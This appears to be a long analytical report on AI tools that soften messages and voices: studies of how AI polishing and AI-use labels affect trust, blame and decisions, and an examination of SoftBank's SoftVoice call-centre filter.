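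The revised messages may also have misled recipients about which customers were friendlier to begin with. Hagedorn and colleagues compared people who took the friendly advice with people who received it and changed nothing. Those who changed nothing had written slightly friendlier messages, scoring 4.01 for positive tone, while the originals of those who took the advice scored 3.82 and 3.72. Revision raised those scores to 4.66 and 4.72, which put the people who took the advice ahead. Recipients' impressions of the customers reversed in the same way. Polishing by Llama also sometimes reversed the ranking of hostile and mild comments, but in this study people did the rewriting.

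Sounding tougher backfired, making recipients less willing to make concessions by half a point after tailored advice and a full point after random advice. Van Kleef found the opposite with angry buyers, but differences between the two experiments could explain this. Van Kleef's students were bargaining for themselves, while the people playing the repair shop had nothing at stake. They had little reason to work out what an irritated customer would accept, and may simply have reacted to the irritation. The shop had also come most of the way towards the customer's demands, so a harsher message may have seemed unfair.

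Some revisions changed more than tone. One customer wrote, "Im a bit happy but would like the warranty to be the same." In the revised version, the customer threatened to go elsewhere unless the shop cut the price of parts or extended the warranty. A recipient who refused to concede after reading this may have been responding to the threat. This limits what the experiment shows about tone alone, although people who use writing tools do change content and tone together.

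The evidence on softening an angry email is better for impressions than for bargaining. The paper reports how friendly advice affected recipients' impressions and how assertive advice affected concessions, but not whether the friendlier messages won better terms. Recipients might also have reacted differently if they had known about the assistant, since people treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's character, according to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025).

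### Choosing whom to keep talking to

The strongest experimental case for softening comes from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025, revised 2026), which studies whether AI suggestions affect who stays in touch with whom when people disagree about politics. In 80 online sessions, 711 US residents discussed a topic on which their session was divided. They began in groups of three or four and talked for four three-minute rounds. After each round, they could stay, join another group or start a new one.

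Twenty sessions had no AI help. In forty others, GPT-4o suggested a new message whenever someone in the group posted, and participants could send, edit or ignore it. Half of these sessions used individual suggestions, for which the model received only the participant's own opinion and was instructed to reinforce it, "even if it is divisive". The other half used relational suggestions, for which the model also received the opinions of the rest of the group and was instructed to acknowledge others' points, look for common ground and sound cooperative, while staying consistent with the participant's own view.

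An individual suggestion for someone who opposed stricter immigration requirements was that "fear-driven narratives only distract" from practical solutions. A relational one was that "prioritizing children's safety is key, but supporting migrants can enrich our community".

The main measure was stance assortativity, the correlation between the opinions of people who share a group. It would be 1 if everyone talked only to people who agreed with them exactly, and around 0 if opinion made no difference to who talked to whom. Assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 over the session with relational suggestions, but stayed level or rose slightly without AI. Individual suggestions had no significant effect on assortativity, but widened the average gap in opinion between groups.

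The groups became more mixed because of how people moved between them. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated opinion during the session. About a third left their group after each round, with or without AI help, but with relational suggestions they were more likely to end up among people who disagreed with them.

A cooperative tone became common in the conversations even though participants didn't rely heavily on the tool. In the relational sessions, 37% of messages were AI-generated, and a quarter of participants never used a suggestion. Across both kinds of help, people sent 96% of the suggestions they used unedited. The people who used the suggestions most also sent the most messages, which spread the tone. Even the messages participants wrote themselves were more positive than those in sessions without AI.

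In May 2026, Huq and colleagues ran twenty further sessions in which participants saw a permanent on-screen instruction to acknowledge others' points and find common ground, but got no suggested messages. Participants wrote slightly more positively, but their groups stayed as divided as groups without help. These sessions took place nine months or more after the rest, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. The result is still plausible, because people in an argument often find it hard to write a conciliatory message even when they want to.

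Why people stayed is less clear. Groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more mixed in the next round, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how positive a conversation was, so something else could explain the link. Another clue is that tone changed less with disagreement when people had relational suggestions. Without AI, a person's messages became less positive the further their opinion was from the rest of the group's, by 0.028 on the sentiment score for each point of difference. With relational suggestions, the decline was only about 0.002.

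Tone had been a faint sign of how far apart two people's opinions were, and the suggestions almost removed it. This may have helped people who would otherwise have left because of rudeness and missed arguments worth hearing. But some may have stayed because they didn't realise how strongly the others disagreed with them. The main measures were opinions, messages and group membership, which can't separate these two effects. A study could separate them by asking people to guess each other's opinions.

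The discussions were also brief and between strangers, and the researchers warn that keeping people in contact isn't always good, for example when one is harassing another. A threatening tone is a good reason to leave a conversation. The individual suggestions came from an unusually combative prompt, so they show how a writing assistant could push groups apart, but not that an ordinary polish button does.

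### When softening changes a decision

The moderators were about as accurate with softened comments as with the originals because they had to judge whether a comment attacked a group, and most paraphrases didn't change that. The people playing the repair shop had to judge a customer they knew only from a sentence, so changing its tone changed much of their evidence. Softening also changes much of the evidence for people choosing a discussion group, since how others speak to them is a large part of what they are choosing.

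Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay tests fit this pattern. After 100 relays, readers found one text much less balanced than the original, but their support for the policy it discussed was unchanged. Readers rated relayed personal posts as less genuine and less likely to stick with them. People can judge a policy using whatever arguments are left, but to decide whether to comfort a friend, they also need to believe the friend is upset.

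These comparisons are only suggestive because the studies used different people, tasks and kinds of alteration. A direct test would show one group of readers the same softened messages, then ask some of them what should be done about the problem and others what they think of the sender.

Seeing the original should matter most when the softened version leaves out what the reader has to judge, such as a slur. On average, moderators did as well with paraphrases alone as with paraphrases and a button that showed the original, so the button is probably most useful in a few difficult cases. It also helps only if readers suspect that something is missing.

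A phone call has no sentence to click on, but Lee and colleagues suggest letting workers switch the filter on and off or choose which features of the voice it changes. An operator could then listen to the real voice when a caller's words and tone didn't seem to match. This would help with a customer who calmly says they are closing their account, but less with a caller who describes the problem plainly and sounds desperate only in the original voice.

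None of the four studies tested a decision about urgency, such as which caller should speak to a nurse first. HateBuffer's severity ratings come closest, but Park and colleagues compared only average ratings, which can't show whether paraphrasing would keep the worst comments at the front of a moderator's queue or push some of them back, as polishing by Llama did.

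## How known or suspected AI use affects trust and blame

The people who played the repair shop didn't know that an assistant had helped customers reword their messages. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues tested what happens when recipients do know. They expected a label disclosing AI help to make any message, kind or unkind, weaker evidence about its sender.

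### Labels on apologies and blame

In their first experiment, 119 people imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event goes badly, and John sends a short message that either apologises or blames the participant. Half the participants saw a label under the message, "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". All of them then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to write this way, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two answers into a score:

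score = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help a reader tell a warm person from a cold one. With the label, the apology's score fell from 0.75 to 0.50 and the blame's rose from 0.39 to 0.50. Only the change for the apology was statistically significant, so the one for blame may be due to chance.

A second experiment, with 280 people, added messages of thanks and bragging and asked how warm John seemed on a seven-point scale.

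| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops were large, about 0.9 standard deviations for thanks and 1.3 for the apology. The rises for bragging and blame were not statistically significant, but with about 35 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It gives good evidence that a label makes a kind message count for less, and only weak evidence that it does the same for an unkind one.

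John also seemed less competent with the label (4.09 against 4.70, averaged over the four messages). When the researchers asked why John had used AI, people mostly mentioned ability, usually trouble finding the right words. Others mentioned a delicate subject or a lack of time. Only 9 of the 145 reasons concerned John's character. People seem to give less credit for an apology written with AI help, but they don't seem to think the sender is a bad person.

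### Recipients who don't know

Most messages don't say whether AI helped write them. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 US adults to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, a nanny application, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had drafted all four, but the researchers gave different groups different accounts of who wrote them. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and diligence, and the researchers standardised and averaged the ratings.

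| What participants learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The second and last rows differ by 1.69 standard deviations, a very large gap. But people who were told nothing about AI use judged Alex as if Alex had written every word.

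Zhu and Molnar used the uncertain group to estimate how suspicious people are once someone raises the possibility. If that group's impression is an average of the other two, weighted by how likely people think each is, the implied probability of AI use is

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.20

The researchers call this overly trusting because 46% of participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That comparison is a little unfair, since participants had done so on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or about one day in six, and presumably not for every message on those days. One in five could be a fair guess for an ordinary email, but it is probably too low for these polished emails of over 200 words. The clearer sign of naivety is that the group told nothing about AI use gave ratings that imply no suspicion.

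People may also suspect AI use more than they show. Zhu and Molnar point out that wrongly accusing a friend of sending a machine-written thank-you note could be worse than being fooled by one, so recipients may give senders the benefit of the doubt.

*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second experiment seven months later, with 654 people, gave the same result for a social media post, a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. This time the researchers also asked how much mental effort Alex put in and how accurately the message reflected Alex's feelings. Lower ratings on those two questions fully accounted for the penalty for using AI. People who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely to suspect that others did.

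These situations were imagined, and the "chatbot" condition was extreme. Most people who polish a message with AI write a draft first, and the experiments don't show how harshly a recipient would judge them.

### Suspicion in a real conversation

An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), looked at suspicion between people in real conversations. It concerned smart replies, the short answers that an email or messaging app suggests for a user to tap. According to the paper, these made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail by 2017. Pairs who had smart replies available in a text conversation wrote faster and used more positive language, and under some conditions found each other more cooperative. But people who thought their partner was using the suggestions rated that partner as less cooperative,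 less friendly and more domineering.

Actual and suspected use of smart replies were therefore associated with opposite judgments. The researchers controlled who got smart replies but not who suspected whom, so some people may have suspected a partner of using AI because they already found that partner cold or evasive. Zhu and Molnar randomly assigned what people believed, and their results suggest that belief alone can do serious damage.

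The review *Human 2.0?* notes that smart replies affected a conversation's tone even when the researchers excluded the suggested text from their analysis. People apparently adjusted their own writing to match the suggestions, as they did in the political discussions that Huq and colleagues ran. So even a recipient who knew which lines came from software would underestimate its effect on the lines the sender wrote.

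### Which messages lose most

The size of the penalty depends on how much the AI did and what the message is for. Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California and Anthony Coman of the University of Florida surveyed 1,158 full-time US workers about an email congratulating a team on meeting its goals. Dolan (2025) describes eight versions of the scenario in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*. The sender was either the respondent or a supervisor, and the AI's part ranged from light editing to writing most of the email from a short prompt. Only some respondents could see the prompt.

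As with softened messages, AI help with a supervisor's emails changed people's view of the sender more than their view of the message. University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 93% of respondents agreed that the supervisor was the email's author when AI had made light edits, compared with 25% when AI had written most of it and the prompt was hidden. The supervisor seemed sincere to 83% of respondents after light help and to between 40% and 52% after heavy help. The share who found the email professional fell from 95% to about 70%, yet respondents rated the heavily assisted emails as no less effective, and sometimes slightly more so.

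People were more lenient with themselves. Respondents who imagined sending the email judged their own use about the same whether the AI had done a little or a lot. A manager who judges by how it feels to use the tool will therefore probably underestimate how strongly staff would react to learning about it.

The University of Florida's account adds that employees can often detect AI-written text. Cardon and Coman's survey can't show that, because the researchers told respondents how much AI the sender had used. It measured how staff would react if they found out. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that recipients seldom wonder whether a sender used AI.

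Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, varied the stated share of AI text in finer steps. They showed 261 Japanese readers texts of 18 kinds, including a speech, a diary entry, a letter to a friend in hospital and a tutorial on new equipment. AI had written all of the texts. Readers rated the author, were told that a share of the text, from 0% to 100%, came from AI, with those sentences highlighted, and then rated the author again. The larger the stated share, the further the author's ratings fell on trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability.

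After readers learned that AI had been used, their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring and likability fell most for letters and emails to friends. One reader, told that AI had contributed 10% of an apology letter, doubted that the apology was sincere. Another, told the same about instructions for industrial equipment, assumed that AI had filled in missing details and didn't change the rating. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Everyone rated the same author before and after the disclosure, so some may have lowered their scores because they felt the researchers expected it, but that wouldn't explain why scores fell more for letters than for tutorials.

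*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) comes closest to testing ordinary polishing. Its 547 participants read a message in favour of remote work by a person called JT, presented as either a work email or a social media post. Some learned that JT had used an AI tool to help "refine and present their thoughts". On a seven-point scale, participants rated JT's trustworthiness in the work email at 5.53 when JT had written alone and 5.38 when AI had helped, a difference that could be due to chance. In the social media post, the rating fell from 5.59 to 4.80 with AI help. When AI had written the whole message, the rating was about 4.1 in both formats.

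Using AI to polish a work email that argues a case may therefore do its sender very little harm, even when the recipient knows. AI use harmed the supervisors' congratulations much more because such emails mainly serve as evidence that the boss cares. Tone signals matter most in messages of that kind, so people have most reason to hide AI help where readers would most want to know about it.

### Whether disclosure itself costs trust

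In these studies the researchers revealed the AI use, whereas Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested what happens when users reveal it themselves. Across thirteen experiments, people had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who didn't. Those disclosing it included professors, analysts, artists, supervisors, subordinates and investment funds. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in all, according to the two researchers' article *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025). A favourable view of technology reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The effect appeared under several wordings of the disclosure, and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

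Schilke and Reimann say trust falls because the user loses legitimacy, the sense that someone is behaving as a person in their role should. In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they argue that disclosure makes the user's conduct seem less typical, then less committed, then less authentic, which lowers trust. A general dislike of algorithms doesn't explain the drop in trust. If legitimacy is the cause, the drop should shrink as AI help becomes normal, though the researchers say it's unclear whether it will.

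In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts trusted research summaries more, and rated them higher, when the summaries disclosed a model's involvement. Many of these readers thought scientists ought to disclose AI use, so they may have taken the label as a sign of integrity. Without a label, they focused on looking for robotic phrasing and words such as "delve". These findings may not apply to personal messages, which people often read to judge the writer's feelings, such as whether an apology is sincere.

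Sahebi and colleagues asked participants how important it is to disclose AI help with writing, and the average answer was 5.40 out of 7. They also asked how a disclosure would affect participants' view of a text, and the average was 4.17, which is almost neutral. But participants had just rated JT as less trustworthy when they learned that AI was involved, at least when the text was a social media post or AI had written all of it. People seem to want others to disclose AI use but not to expect that they will think less of those who do.

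### Who answers for the message

An AI intermediary can also affect responsibility for a message. If an email causes offence, or is too mild to warn anyone, the sender can say that the AI chose the words. There is little evidence on whether senders feel less responsible, or on the separate question of whether recipients accept the excuse.

Draxler and colleagues, as summarised in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), found that writers feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors. Earlier research cited by Sahebi and colleagues found that the more help a writer gets, the less people regard them as the text's author or as responsible for it. The same happened when the help came from a person, so the effect comes partly from getting help at all, as with a ghostwriter.

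Writers also usually leave the AI's text unchanged. In the political study by Röttger and colleagues, they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some saw a warning, for instance that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, and had to acknowledge it twice. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the text or preferred it to their own. Writers may be handing over some responsibility along with the wording, but they may equally have liked the text or had nothing at stake in a paragraph for an online study. None of this research directly measured whether people felt less responsible for a message because software had changed its tone.

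An experiment by Hohenstein and Jung (2020) suggests that recipients sometimes accept AI involvement as an excuse. People held text conversations that went well or badly, with or without smart replies. When a conversation with smart replies failed, they tended to attribute some of the failure to the AI. *Human 2.0?* describes the AI as a scapegoat, and Hohenstein and Jung call it a "moral crumple zone". The phrase originally described a human operator who takes the blame for a machine's failure, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Here the AI takes blame that would otherwise fall on the human.

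*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found the reverse. When a team's work led to a morally bad outcome, people held its human member more responsible if the other member was an AI than if it was another person. The paper's proposed explanation is that people attribute different amounts of autonomy to humans and AI. A human colleague can share the blame as an equal, but an AI presumably seems to act only within limits set by someone else.

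Both results may be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Hohenstein and Jung compared a partner who had AI suggestions with a partner who had no help, so the AI could take some of the blame. The later paper compared an AI teammate with a human one, and an AI takes less blame than a person would. If both are right, a manager who sends a cruel email can shift a little of the blame to the software but could shift more to a human assistant who had drafted it. The settings also differed, with an awkward chat in one study and a moral failure in the other, and nobody seems to have tested both comparisons in the same experiment.

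Khadpe and colleagues think people scapegoat the AI partly because its involvement makes a message weaker evidence about the sender. A sender whose harsh message is labeled as AI-assisted may therefore get some benefit of the doubt. That would be fair if the software had added the harshness, but unfair if the sender was angry and the software had only tidied up the grammar.

The experiments also don't test the case that matters most for softened warnings, in which harm comes from what the AI's wording left out and the recipient doesn't know AI was used. Suppose an employee has an AI system polish an email about a safety fault, and the manager, seeing no urgency, does nothing. The manager can't blame software they don't know about. The studies don't cover platforms that rewrite a message on its way to the reader, either. A sender who never chose the alteration has a much better claim not to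 be responsible for it.

### The honest sender's problem

Together these findings give senders a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Röttger and colleagues had 802 readers play a game in which each got 20 pence and chose how much to pass to the writer of a political paragraph. The writer would receive triple that amount and could return some of it, so passing more showed more trust. Readers didn't know whether AI had helped. They passed 1.56 pence more to writers whose paragraphs came from AI. The difference was 0.58 pence when the AI version had barely changed how readers saw the writer, and 2.49 pence when it had changed their view a lot.

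Writers who hid the AI's help gained the most trust when the text misrepresented them most. Writers who admit to using the same tool can expect to lose trust. In Dolan's 2026 article, Molnar says this puts people who can't or won't use AI at a disadvantage, while heavy users seem more articulate and face no penalty unless they disclose their use.

The main deterrent to hiding AI use is the risk of being caught. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by somebody else reduces trust more than disclosure does. If it reduced trust twice as much, senders would lose less trust on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure was below one half, even before counting any trust gained from the polished text. Recipients rarely suspect anything, so the chance for a personal email is probably far below that. A legal duty to disclose would remove the choice, but experiments with compulsory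 disclosure suggest that senders would still lose trust.

### Whether a label restores the lost tone

Disclosure would be easier to defend if it gave readers back the evidence of sincerity that AI polishing removes. Suppose 100 people each owe someone an apology, and 60 of them mean it. Without AI help, 80% of the sincere people and 30% of the others write an apology that sounds warm. That makes 48 warm apologies from sincere people and 12 from insincere ones, so a warm apology is sincere 80% of the time.

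Now suppose that half of each group use a model that makes every apology sound warm.

| Situation | Kind of apology | Number | Share that are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | Warm | 60 | 80% |
| | Cool | 40 | 30% |
| Half use AI, no labels | Warm | 80 | 67.5% |
| | Cool | 20 | 30% |
| Half use AI, all labelled | Warm, no label | 30 | 80% |
| | Warm, labelled | 50 | 60% |
| | Cool | 20 | 30% |

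Labels that disclose AI use stop recipients from reading too much into a polished apology, and they let a warm apology that someone wrote alone count for as much as it did before. People who don't use AI gain the most, because without labels, readers who knew how common AI polishing was would have to discount unassisted messages too.

The labelled apologies are sincere 60% of the time, the same rate a recipient would have guessed without reading them. A recipient who sees the label learns that the warmth is uninformative but still can't tell which 30 of the 50 senders meant it. This matches Khadpe and colleagues' result, in which the labelled apology scored 0.50, and Chen and Chen's finding that telling a reader about the polishing did little to recover the lost signs of hostility.

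Readers may also adjust for AI use in the wrong direction. Language models mostly soften the messages they polish, so a message that still sounds hostile afterwards probably came from someone at least that hostile. Readers should therefore take blame more seriously when the message is labelled as AI-assisted, but participants in the John experiments, if anything, took it less seriously. They would have been right only if John had asked the AI to make him sound tougher, and they couldn't tell from the label whether he had.

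The brief labels in these studies also cover very different kinds of help. Fixing only the grammar removed almost no tone in Chen and Chen's tests, so a reader who discounts a proofread message ignores good evidence. A label that distinguished proofreading from rewriting would avoid this, and Cardon and Coman's respondents did judge light edits far more favorably. But *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of 40 news readers, found that a detailed account of AI's contribution lowered trust, while a one-line label did not. If personal messages work the same way, a sender who had a model rewrite a whole apology would keep more trust by using the vague label.

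## Voice filters in call centres

A call centre can install a voice filter that makes callers sound calmer to the operator. The operator works with the filter, but the caller may not know about it. This tends to be the reverse of an AI-polished apology, where the sender has chosen to use the tool and the recipient usually doesn't know.

### How a filter works during a call

A digital phone line carries speech as a stream of at least 8,000 numbers a second, each recording the sound pressure at one instant. A real-time filter takes this stream in slices of a few hundredths of a second and must process each slice almost as soon as it arrives.

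The filter starts by measuring features that change when people get angry. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. In ordinary speech this is often around 100 times a second for men and 200 for women, and it is much faster when they shout. Intensity is the energy in the sound, which listeners hear as loudness. Roughness is the harsh quality of a scream, which software can measure as very rapid fluctuations in loudness. Mood is hard to judge from a single slice of audio, so the filter also needs to track how these values change over a second or more.

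Loudness and high pitch are better evidence of agitation than of anger. Fear also makes a voice louder and higher, and so does talking next to a busy road. Reuters (2024), in *SoftBank Corp aims to help call centre workers*, quoted SoftBank as saying that its software uses emotion recognition, which normally means a model trained on recordings that people have labelled by emotion. Such a model can pick up subtler differences, but it will still sometimes mistake a frightened caller for an angry one and calm a voice that the operator needed to hear unaltered.

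The filter then changes the sound, most simply by lowering the pitch, flattening its rises and falls, or turning down the loud parts. Lee and colleagues used these kinds of pitch changes in their listening study, and flattening made callers sound robotic. A more elaborate method is voice conversion. One neural network extracts the sequence of vowels and consonants, keeping as little as possible of how the voice sounded, and another generates new speech with the same sequence in a calmer voice. This can sound more natural, but the software can get a sound wrong because it generates the speech from scratch, and shouting distorts vowels. Errors in names and account numbers would probably matter most, since an operator can't guess those from context.

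Neither method needs to work out what the words mean, so a filter that leaves the words alone will pass on an insult intact.

Voice conversion works better when the model can wait for the sounds that follow, because people pronounce each speech sound differently depending on its neighbours, but waiting delays the call. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms standards, has long advised keeping the delay in each direction below about 0.15 seconds. Human operators in Japanese call centres take 0.31 seconds on average to reply, according to Telecompaper's *NTT develops voice AI that cuts response times by more than 50%*. A filter that used the whole 0.15 seconds would lengthen that gap by about half for the caller. An angry caller might take the pause for reluctance, or start talking again just as the operator begins to answer.

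Because of the time limit, the filter also has to estimate a caller's mood mostly from what they have already said, so the start of a sudden shout may get through.

### SoftVoice

SoftBank announced its filter in May 2024 and planned to start selling it by the end of March 2026. Edwards (2024) reported in *SoftBank plans to cancel out angry customer voices using AI* that the company had already been working on the idea for three years. The project came out of an in-house programme for new business ideas, and SoftBank at first called it "emotion canceling".

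Toshiyuki Nakatani, the SoftBank employee who started the project, had seen a news report about customers abusing staff. According to *SoftBank AI to soften complaining customers’ voices for BPOs* (2024), he thought a yelling voice would be less frightening if it belonged to Medama-Oyaji, a character in the anime *GeGeGe no Kitaro*. The version under development that year let operators choose from several male and female voices. An operator who heard a replacement voice might not recognise someone who had called the day before, or notice that a caller sounded elderly or ill. SoftBank says the finished product adjusts pitch and intensity, so it may keep more of the caller's own voice.

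The early training data came from ten Japanese actors, who performed more than 100 phrases in various emotions, giving over 10,000 recordings. By the launch on 2 February 2026, the data had grown to 60,000 hours of speech, including shouting, according to *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026), a Yomiuri Shimbun story carried by Asia News Network. How much of it came from real callers matters, because an actor's anger is probably more obvious than that of someone trying to stay polite through a third call about the same bill.

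Besides changing voices, SoftVoice suppresses background noise, records calls and plays automated warnings to callers who are abusive or stay on the line too long. The warnings come in three levels, and a manager has to approve them, according to AdverTimes's *「熊殺すな！」「AI使うな!!」* (2026), a Japanese advertising-trade article on how employers are protecting staff.

Edwards wrote in 2024 that SoftBank's software leaves a slight trace of anger so that the operator can still gauge the caller's mood, and TechSpot also described it as designed to let the operator tell that the caller is upset. Both were describing a product still in development, and neither said how much anger remains. It is unclear how widely call centres use the filter, since neither SoftBank's launch announcement nor the Yomiuri's story named a company that had adopted it.

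### What the 30% figures measure

SoftBank says that SoftVoice reduced an index of perceived anger by more than 30% compared with the unprocessed voice. The Yomiuri reported a similar figure for a different measure, saying that pilot trials reduced the mental burden on employees by over 30%.

The index measures how a voice sounds. AdverTimes. describes it as covering listeners' impressions of anger in a trial with about 300 people. Workers' mental burden could depend just as much on what callers say, how many calls there are and whether the operator can help. The index and mental burden probably move together to some extent, but the HateBuffer moderators found softened comments milder and were in no better mood.

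The numbers match, so the newspaper was probably describing the anger test loosely. SoftBank says only that its results "suggest" the system can reduce psychological stress, and it would probably have made a stronger claim if it had measured a 30% fall in stress directly.

An average fall of 30% also doesn't show how much an operator can still infer about a caller's anger. For example, if listeners would rate two callers' unfiltered anger at 8 and 4 out of 10, two filters could both meet SoftBank's figure but differ in how easily an operator could tell which caller was angrier.

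| | Very angry caller | Mildly angry caller | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Filter that lowers every rating by 30% | 5.6 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Filter that softens mainly the angriest voices | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.4 |

With the filter in the middle row, operators could learn that a rating of 5.6 now means a very angry caller. This is mostly a shift, although the smaller gap makes mistakes more likely because people don't judge voices precisely. With the filter in the last row, the two callers sound nearly the same, which is close to a collapse. Designers have a reason to favour the last row, since operators most want the angriest voices softened. SoftBank could show whether its filter is closer to a shift or a collapse by publishing separate ratings for mild and severe anger.

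Neither 30% figure measures whether customers got their problems solved. SoftBank reports that the filter had no measurable negative effect on call quality or on the time operators spent on calls, which is reassuring about delay and garbled words. But call time is a poor guide to whether an operator understood how serious a problem was, because a call can also be short when the caller gives up and decides to switch companies.

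A better test would switch the filter on for a random half of calls, then compare how many callers in each half rang again about the same problem, how many cancelled their service and how many urgent cases the operators missed. A large call centre could manage the 15,000 or so calls needed in each half for a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in cancellations from 10% to 11%.

One retailer's experience with a different AI tool gives some reason to insist on testing voice filters in live use. Cainz tried AI summaries of customer calls, according to the trade magazine CallCenter Japan (2026). The pilot suggested they would cut the work after each call from 240 seconds to 60, but in normal operation few operators used the tool and the company's performance measures didn't change. When Cainz asked operators why, it found that correcting misheard words made extra work and that the bullet-point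 summaries lost customers' own words and nuance. Cainz now uses a separate prompt when a record needs to keep what the customer said. A voice filter may do better, but a pilot with 300 people would not reveal this sort of problem.

### Harassment and legitimate complaints

A SoftBank official told the Yomiuri that often "it is difficult to draw a clear line between customer harassment and legitimate complaints". The official concluded that removing only the upsetting part and keeping the content works well.

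Companies have good reason not to hang up on callers who shout. Some of these callers have been overcharged for months, and a company that can't tell them apart from bullies will cut off customers it owes money to. A voice filter lets the operator keep listening to everyone. If the alternative is no complaint at all, a softened complaint is clearly better for both the customer and the company.

The difficulty of telling harassment from complaint is a weaker argument against letting operators hear the real voice, because it means they need all the available evidence, including tone. The filter also requires a line to be drawn, since the software has to classify some voices as aggressive enough to change. Automated warnings have a similar problem. A long call can prompt a warning, and someone with a complicated and entirely fair complaint may well stay on the phone for a long time. Requiring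 a manager's approval helps if the manager listens to the caller and doesn't just check the length of the call.

How much harassment the filter hides from the operator depends on whether the harassment is mainly in the words or in the voice. Employers in Japan have had to take measures against customer harassment since 1 October 2026. SoftBank's guide to the new duty, *義務化された「カスハラ対策」、企業が行なうべき5つのポイント* (2026), lists insults, unjustified demands for refunds and threats to post on social media as possible examples, and excludes legitimate complaints. An operator can recognise most of these examples from a transcript, so the filter would do little to hide them.

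The public seems to give more weight to the voice. *カスハラ対策義務化スタート！* (Imai, 2026) describes a survey by the research company Macromill in which more than 80% of respondents counted shouting or an intimidating manner as harassment. About half worried that companies would treat legitimate complaints as harassment. A filter could help people with this worry, since an operator who doesn't hear the shouting is less likely to dismiss the caller as a bully. It could equally leave an operator who has been shouted at with no way to show that it happened.

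The official's remark therefore supports using the filter instead of ending calls, and using it to protect angry customers who have valid complaints. It doesn't show that operators with a filter will judge complaints as well as operators without one.

### What callers know and what the recording keeps

SoftBank's launch announcement doesn't mention telling callers that the software changes their voices. Callers can hear the warnings, but those are about their behaviour. A company could easily disclose the filter in its recorded hold message. Some callers would resent it. Others might say more in words if they knew the operator wouldn't hear the shouting in their voices, which would restore some of what the filter removes.

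Research on altered voices suggests that callers would care if a filter changed their voices without their knowledge. Jean-Julien Aucouturier, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS, and colleagues asked people whether it was morally acceptable to change voices with software. *The technology making voice calls more cheerful*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research-results service, reports that participants generally accepted it, even when users lied to the other person about it. Aucouturier said the only real obstacle seemed to be software altering a speaker's voice without the speaker knowing. The participants were mostly young, educated people from Western countries, so callers in Japan may feel differently.

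The effects of a voice filter also depend on which version of the call the company records. SoftBank lists recording as a feature for compliance, quality control and risk management, but does not specify whether the recording contains the original voice or the softened one. If it contains the original, a supervisor reviewing a disputed call can hear how the customer sounded, and the filter has hidden the anger only from the operator during the call. A recording of just the softened voice would leave no way to hear the original tone later. It would also hurt the operators the filter is meant to protect, because an operator who reported an abusive caller would have a recording of somebody speaking calmly.

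Keeping the original recording also has drawbacks, because someone has to listen to it and recordings of distressed people are sensitive. But a reviewer can choose when to listen and can stop, which an operator on a live call often can't do.

### Changing the agent's voice

Aucouturier and Marco Liuni, who worked on ANGUS, the software that adds roughness to voices, founded the company Alta Voce to sell voice alteration to call centres. They tested their tools with over 2,000 agents at 15 sites, in countries including Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands. One tool makes agents sound as though they are smiling, which is possible because smiling changes the shape of the mouth and brightens the voice. Others make the customer easier to understand, for instance by removing background noise.

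The researchers ran an A/B test in which some calls used the tool and others didn't, so any difference was probably due to the tool. Making speech clearer and adding the "smile" raised sales per hour by 3% to 6%. For an agent who makes 16 sales a day, that is about half a sale to one sale more.

The trial is better evidence than SoftBank's in one respect, because it measured what customers did on real calls. It also shows that quite small changes to a voice can affect decisions. But it didn't test whether voice filters calm angry callers, so it isn't evidence that they do. Liuni says that voice alteration can reduce angry exchanges and employee fatigue, but that is a founder's view of the product, and the published sales figure measures neither effect.

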